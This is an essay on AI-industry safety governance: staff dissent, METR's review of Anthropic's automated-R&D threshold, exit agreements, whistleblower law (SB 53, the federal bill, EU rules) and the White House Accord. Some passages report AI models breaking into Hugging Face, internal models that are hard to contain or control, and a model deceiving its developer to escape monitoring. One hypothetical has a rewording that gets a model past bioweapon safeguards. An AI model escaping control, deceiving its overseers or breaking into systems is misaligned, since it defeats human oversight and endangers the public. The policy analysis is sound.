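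Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Nothing in the coverage suggests that Anthropic punished either man, whereas Devin Kim says xAI fired him for raising safety concerns internally. Yet the replies from the two senior Anthropic researchers also fit the pattern of absorption, because they confirmed the most frightening part of Coxon's message and Anthropic stayed in the race he had objected to.

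On October 8 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He asked for more than Coxon, who had urged researchers to consider whether to keep their heads down or "call for different conditions", which they could do without resigning.

Safety researchers have a good argument for leaving. Their work can make a model more useful and easier to sell, and their reputation makes the company look careful. Resigning withdraws both, and former employees can speak without worrying about their next promotion.

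But Hubinger sees internal test results that Bengio cannot, and can object before a release instead of after it. His comments carried weight partly because he still worked at Anthropic. If only the most alarmed researchers follow Bengio's advice, the company will keep building with a less worried staff, as OpenAI did after the departures of 2024.

Leaving would have more effect if many people did it together. More than 700 OpenAI employees brought Altman back within days by threatening to resign, but safety staff have never made a threat on that scale. Earlier dissenters could also reward a more careful employer by joining it, as Leike did. Coxon had already moved from OpenAI to Anthropic and had no obviously safer competitor to join.

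Someone who stays can best justify it by pointing to a decision they changed. Confidentiality usually keeps such decisions from the public.

### METR's reviews

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The number was important because the scaling policy sets a threshold at double the rate of progress. Anthropic reaches it if it observes or expects its models to improve twice as fast as they would without much help from AI, and if automated research is a plausible cause. The policy gives an example in which a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective scale, which combines computing power and efficiency. At double the rate, the gain would be:

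9 × 9 = 81-fold in one year

A private version of the report, which METR could read, was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and that the company thought it more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In the policy's example, that would mean a 76-fold gain instead of an 81-fold one, which is a trivial difference when the measurement is so uncertain.

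METR suggested that the August report would have been more informative if it had put the speed-up at roughly two instead of below two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, and also thought those models might already have crossed the threshold.

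METR had much better access at Anthropic than it got at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in. Its staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received permission to use the models. Most of the team judged that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. A factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up.

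Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers accelerate. It therefore uses the race argument to justify secrecy as well as speed, and the secrecy is also good for its business. McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR was able to state where they affected its conclusions, but it wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

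The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepted the redactions as a condition of getting any report at all, but in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) he also urged Congress to subpoena the full version. The terms had been stricter for METR's October review of the risk report's section on misaligned models. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report. The company could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing.

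Early in November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the company appeared to have already crossed it. On November 10, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said it had based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

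METR may have sped up the announcement, but Anthropic had already signaled it. The filing gave the company another reason to be candid, because misleading investors can bring legal penalties.

Anthropic had already written down the most important doubt in August. Under its policy, at least 200 employees should have received the unredacted report, so some of them could have noticed that the public version sounded more certain. Nobody outside the company knows whether any of them objected. The public learned of the difference from an outside reviewer that had seen both versions, and Anthropic could have redacted that part of the review.

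When a model meets the threshold, Anthropic must get an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers it. Anthropic also plans stronger security and closer monitoring of its own AI development. It does not have to stop, whereas OpenAI's policy committed that company to pausing development at the "Critical" level of hacking ability.

### Amodei's call for a slower pace

In September 2026, Amodei called on AI companies to slow down, mainly citing AI's growing role in building its own successors. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, backed the call. In November, Amodei, who opposes a general pause, proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the leading companies, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90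 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", accusing Amodei of seeking rules that would benefit his own company. The charge is plausible because Anthropic can afford assessments and resident evaluators more easily than a startup can, and slowing everyone down tends to keep the leading companies ahead. Amodei also published the plan while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and Nolan had reported that the company's valuation could approach $2 trillion.

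But a self-interested proposal can still be a good one, and these rules would also restrict Anthropic. The government could block its training runs, and the waiting period would set companies back more the more AI speeds up their research. If Anthropic really is progressing at twice its old rate, it would lose as much progress in a wait of 60 to 90 days as it used to make in four to six months.

A better test of Amodei's sincerity would be whether Anthropic observes the 90-day waiting period before any law requires it. The company's own argument gives it a reason not to, since a less careful rival could use the time to catch up. Amodei's plan gives employees a public standard to hold him to, but they could not report a breach through the anonymous channel because it would not violate the scaling policy.

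### Staff who doubt their models can be released

On November 24, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

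"Many" could mean a few dozen people or several hundred, and employees who are losing an argument have more reason to talk to reporters. Even so, the same doubts appeared at both companies, and having a chief executive who shares the worry had not resolved them at Anthropic.

OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, but that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The Hugging Face break-in supports Anthropic's last point, because the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI had never meant to release. An internal model can also keep helping to build its successor, which is the process METR had been measuring.

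Much of the danger may therefore remain even if employees persuade Anthropic not to release a model. They would also need a say over training and internal use, decisions that the scaling policy normally leaves to Amodei and McCandlish.

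## Speaking outside the company: letters, contracts and law

An employee who loses an argument about training or releasing a model can still take it to a regulator, a reporter or the public. Outsiders may be able to force an answer that nobody inside the company could get. But the employee risks dismissal, a lawsuit over confidential information and the hostility of former colleagues. Until 2024, people leaving OpenAI also risked losing shares they had already earned.

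### OpenAI's exit agreements

AI companies pay much of their staff's compensation in equity that vests in stages, and employees normally keep their vested equity when they leave. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing OpenAI employees could lose all of theirs if they refused to sign an exit agreement. The agreement barred them from criticizing the company for the rest of their lives and from admitting that the agreement existed (Piper, quoted in Willison, 2024).

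Piper followed up with leaked documents showing that OpenAI expected people to sign fairly quickly, according to AllSides' *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees* (2024). A California employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual", Business Insider reported.

OpenAI said it had never canceled anyone's vested equity, but the threat could still discourage former employees from criticizing the company. Suppose a former researcher has $2 million in vested equity and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that OpenAI would cancel it if they gave a critical interview. The interview would have an expected cost of $200,000 and no financial benefit. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, refused to sign the agreement even though he expected to give up most of his family's wealth. Few people would do the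 same, so the public mostly heard from those who could afford to speak or had little to lose.

Altman apologized after the first report, writing in a post quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* that he had not known about the provision and should have. But the leaked documents included corporate papers from April 2023 that contained the equity terms and his signature, and Gizmodo took this to suggest that he did know. He signed those papers a year before he disowned the terms, though a busy chief executive can sign papers without reading every clause, so the signature does not prove he was lying.

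On May 23, 2024, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also dropped the non-disparagement clause from future exit papers and released former employees from their promises not to criticize the company, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). The exception covers people whom OpenAI had promised not to criticize in return. They may well include senior people who negotiated their departures, and who often know the most.

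Ordinary confidentiality agreements stayed in place, so a former employee could now call OpenAI reckless but could not publish a confidential test result to prove it.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies addressed that problem on June 4, 2024, in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). They argued that employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account while governments lacked effective oversight. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and all four who still worked there signed anonymously. The signers also wrote, seven months after OpenAI's board had fired Altman and taken him back, that they did not believe special corporate structures were enough.

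They asked AI companies to accept four principles, which have had mixed success:

| Request | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| No contract terms against risk-related criticism, and no loss of vested equity for it | OpenAI had dropped most such terms shortly before the letter. Anthropic's policy bars terms that would stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. |
| A verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body | Partly met. Anthropic has an anonymous channel that reports to its board, and California now requires one at every large developer. The independent body is missing. |
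| A culture in which staff may criticize the company's technology in public, while protecting trade secrets | Senior Anthropic researchers have done so and kept their jobs. No US law requires a company to allow it. |
| No retaliation for publishing confidential information about risks after other channels have failed | No leading AI company is known to have accepted this. EU law protects some such disclosures. |

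The last request would require the most from a company, because it would let an employee decide that the official channels had failed. William Saunders, one of the signers, tried to narrow it in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* by distinguishing trade secrets from confidential information. Trade secrets are details that would help a competitor copy a system. Confidential information is much broader and includes internal discussions and safety measures that give no competitive advantage. On this view, an employee could reveal that managers had ignored a failed test without revealing how the company trained the model. The signers also accepted that, once a proper anonymous process exists, employees should try it before going public.

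### Legal but dangerous

According to the letter, existing law was not enough because ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried the signers were not yet regulated.

No US law required the internal review that Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India bypassed, or stopped OpenAI from rushing the testing of GPT-4o. An employee who had reported either decision to a state official would have struggled to name a law that OpenAI had broken. Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI fits California's older whistleblower statute more easily because he says he warned about violations of law.

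A legislature can close the gap by protecting reports of danger even when the conduct is legal, or by making more of the dangerous conduct illegal, and California did some of both.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started to train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

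The law's special protections cover employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include the theft of a model's weights that leads to someone's injury, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The protections would cover a person who tests models for hacking skills, but not a salesperson or most of the programmers who build ordinary features. The definition doesn't mention contractors, outside advisers or former employees.

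The employee must have reasonable cause to believe one of two things. The first is that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public because of a catastrophic risk. The law defines that risk as a foreseeable and material chance that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

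- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escape the control of its developer or user

A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count toward the $1 billion.

An employee can also report that the company has broken the part of SB 53 that regulates developers. This may be more useful, because that part requires each large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. Anthropic's scaling policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework began as voluntary promises, but a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework now faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. It can still weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.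 An employee who sees a manager skip a promised test therefore has a violation to report, unless the company has already removed that test from its framework.

SB 53 protects a covered employee's disclosures to California's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or fix the problem. It does not list journalists. A company may not punish an employee for a protected disclosure or use a contract to prevent one.

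Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use it, a lower standard than the reasonable cause required for an outside report. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and actions, so it needs a way to contact anonymous reporters. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, leaving out anyone accused in a given report. This exclusion closes one gap in Anthropic's own rules, which had no special route for complaints about the chief executive.

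The duty to report back is weaker than NASA's formal dissent process. A company could write every month that it was still investigating, and the law doesn't require a senior person to give reasons for rejecting the concern. The updates do leave a record that a court could examine later.

If the company retaliates, the employee can sue. The employee must show that the protected report probably contributed to the company's action, even if it wasn't the main reason. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons. This standard is much higher than "more likely than not", which matters because the company holds most of the records. A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the company's action would frighten other employees into silence. An employee who wins can recover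 legal fees.

In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) nonetheless credited the law with protecting internal reports and requiring companies to tell employees about their rights.

### Ana and Ben

Two hypothetical employees work at the same large developer. One of them, Ana, tests whether models could help someone make a biological weapon. She finds that a simple change of wording gets a new model past its safeguards in 30 of 100 attempts, and that some of the answers would be valuable to an expert. Her manager plans to release the model on Friday. Ana reports this to the attorney general, and the company fires her the next week, citing "poor communication".

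Ana is the kind of employee SB 53 covers. She reported a specific danger that could kill more than 50 people at once, and she told an official on the list. If she sues, the short time between her report and her dismissal will help her show that the report contributed to the dismissal. The company would then need strong evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway, such as warnings it gave her about her communication before she made the report. She could win even if another team later showed that the model's answers were less useful than she thought, because she needed only reasonable cause to believe the danger was real.

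Ben designs features for the company's chatbot. He believes a new companion character will make lonely users dependent on it and push some of them toward suicide. He also writes to the attorney general, and his manager demotes him. SB 53's special protection does not cover Ben, because assessing catastrophic risk is not his job. Moving him to Ana's team would not change this, because the deaths he fears would happen one at a time, and even 100 of them would not count as a single incident that killed more than 50 people.

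California's older statute might help Ben if he reasonably believed the company was breaking some other law, such as the state's rules for companion chatbots. If the feature broke no law but was a bad idea, he would have much less protection. The advisers who warned OpenAI about adult mode raised a concern much like Ben's.

Ana would lose the protection of SB 53 if she sent her results to a newspaper instead of the attorney general. This rule has a good reason, since the newspaper might print the wording that defeats the safeguards. But the attorney general might do nothing, and the law gives Ana no protected way to tell the public so.

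### The federal bill and the European rules

Congress has a broader proposal, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced it in May 2025 with three Democrats and two other Republicans. MeriTalk reported that a Republican and a Democrat would lead a companion bill in the House. The Senate bill would protect people who report security weaknesses, violations of federal law, or failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety. It sets no minimum number of deaths, so Ben would have a much better case under it than under SB 53.

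The bill went to the Senate's health and labor committee on May 15, 2025. LegisLetter's *S. 1792* listed no further action when it was updated in June 2026. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reported that 22 groups had urged the committee to support it. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current session ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

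The European Union extended its general whistleblower directive to breaches of its AI Act on August 2, 2026. The directive protects employees, former staff, contractors and job applicants, even if their report was mistaken, as long as they had reasonable grounds to think it was true. It covers only breaches of law, but the AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce serious risks from their most capable models, which makes many dangers a legal matter. The Act presumes that a model belongs in that group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

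In November 2025, the European Commission's AI Office opened an online tool that lets people report anonymously and exchange messages with officials. The directive also allows a worker to go public in some cases, for example if the authorities have failed to act in time or the worker reasonably fears an imminent danger to the public. This provision is the closest any of these laws comes to the fourth request in the "Right to Warn" letter.

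| | SB 53 | Federal bill | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Not law | In force for AI Act breaches since August 2026 |
| People covered | Employees responsible for the gravest risks | Employees and contractors | Most people with a work connection to the company |
| Subject of the report | Catastrophic danger, or a breach of the state's AI rules | Security weaknesses, federal violations and serious dangers | Breaches of the AI Act |
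| Going to the press | Not protected | Not protected | Protected in some cases |
| After retaliation | Court orders, legal fees and other state remedies | Reinstatement and double back pay | National remedies; the employer must justify its action |

Most leading AI companies are American, which limits the reach of the European rules. An engineer in San Francisco can send a tip to Brussels, but European employment law probably won't stop an American employer from firing that engineer. SB 53 doesn't include foreign regulators in its list of recipients for protected reports either.

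There is almost no public evidence yet of how much anyone uses these protections. California's attorney general must publish an anonymized summary of employees' reports every year, beginning in 2027, but the total will be hard to interpret. If it is close to zero, the companies may be careful, employees may be afraid, or internal channels may be solving problems before anyone reports them to the state.

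### What employers fear

A report about a dangerous model can help people do harm if it becomes public. Ana's evidence would show anyone how to get the model's help with a weapon, and details of a company's security could help thieves steal the model. Employers therefore have a good reason to punish careless handling of such material, but outsiders may be unable to distinguish a dismissal for that reason from retaliation. They cannot tell, for example, whether OpenAI had sound reasons for its reported dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026.

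Trade secrets raise a similar problem. A training method may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and a rival can use it as soon as it leaks. SB 53 is meant to protect both sides. It exempts employees' reports from California's public records law and requires the attorney general to weigh trade secrets and security before passing them to other officials. These provisions answer much of the objection to reporting to the government, but much less of the objection to reporting to the press. Saunders's distinction would help with reports to the press, though safety evidence is not always easy to separate from commercial secrets, as with the evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment.

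Employers also worry about mistaken reports, since an employee may see one alarming test without knowing that another team has fixed the fault. Suppose a company receives 90 such reports over ten years and two people spend a week on each. That adds up to about three and a half years of one person's work, a small burden for a company with thousands of employees. A mistaken accusation in a newspaper can do far more harm, because customers and investors may react before anyone has checked it. The risk of error is therefore a strong reason to try an internal channel or a regulator first, but it does little to justify not having such channels.

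Some reports are malicious, as the anonymous complaints against Drew Cukor of Project Maven may have been. SB 53 partly deals with this by requiring good faith, though an anonymous person's good faith is hard to test.

Industry was divided over SB 53. According to the California Assembly, Anthropic supported the bill, two technology trade groups opposed it, and three other business groups opposed it unless the legislature amended it. These positions applied to the whole bill, including its rules on publishing safety plans, not just the whistleblower section.

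### "Pacing the Frontier"

Employees can reduce their personal risk by speaking together, since a company can dismiss one critic far more easily than 1,000. On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, employees of several AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". In it, they asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

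SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signers on the first day. The total later reached 1,324 (Willison, 2026), about 100 times the number who signed the "Right to Warn" letter two years earlier. The 1,324 included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to fire Altman in 2023.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed too. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's response that the world might at some point need to slow AI down and that it hoped to help develop ways to do so. Altman had said that AI companies "may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

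Employees at those companies therefore risked little by signing. They were making a conditional request to the government, not accusing their employers, so the statement was a weak test of whether the companies tolerate dissent. It was still useful because it let engineers who privately favored a slower pace see that more than 1,000 others agreed, including people several levels above them. Research on silence at work suggests that such signals from senior leaders affect whether people speak up.

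"Pacing the Frontier" would have attracted fewer signatures if it had made a stronger demand. Google's employees had asked their company to give up its Project Maven contract, and OpenAI's had threatened to leave unless Altman returned. The signers of "Pacing the Frontier" made no threats. Jacob Coxon went further, quitting Anthropic six weeks after the letter. Amodei and other chief executives called for a slower pace that September, but it is hard to separate the letter's influence from that of the Hugging Face break-in and the executives' own worries.

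### The White House Accord

The government's main response to the industry's safety problems has been voluntary. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

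1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure they do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts.

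The accord had no dates until December 3, when the administration's AI task force met with the companies. The companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for their controls by December 31. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027. According to a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by then.

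This arrangement resembles the independent technical authority that the *Columbia* investigators wanted at NASA, but the accord's published terms do not give the auditor or the internal team the same independence, the same control over waivers, or the power to stop a release. The terms also do not specify who may serve as an auditor, whether the auditor can test unreleased models or interview staff, or whether the findings will be public.

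The timetable is also loose. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that there is no date by which the auditors must finish. A company could hire a firm on December 31 and meet the deadline before the firm had examined anything. For the first month, the firm might not have a minimum standard to check the company against. METR's team spent eleven weeks on a single question at Anthropic.

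Mascellino reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The accord creates no new legal requirements, although its text says laws may eventually make sense. In its favor, it got six competitors to accept outside auditors within months of the Hugging Face break-in, while the federal whistleblower bill had been in committee for more than a year. Companies can also change a voluntary system quickly if the first audits go badly.

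The accord could let worried employees take their concerns to an outside auditor, who is less likely than a manager to depend on the chief executive's favor and would know which documents to request. But employees may not know whether their confidentiality agreements allow them to talk to an auditor, and SB 53 does not list private auditors among the people to whom they can safely report. Ana would have more legal protection if she took her test results to the attorney general than if she gave them to the auditor her company had hired.
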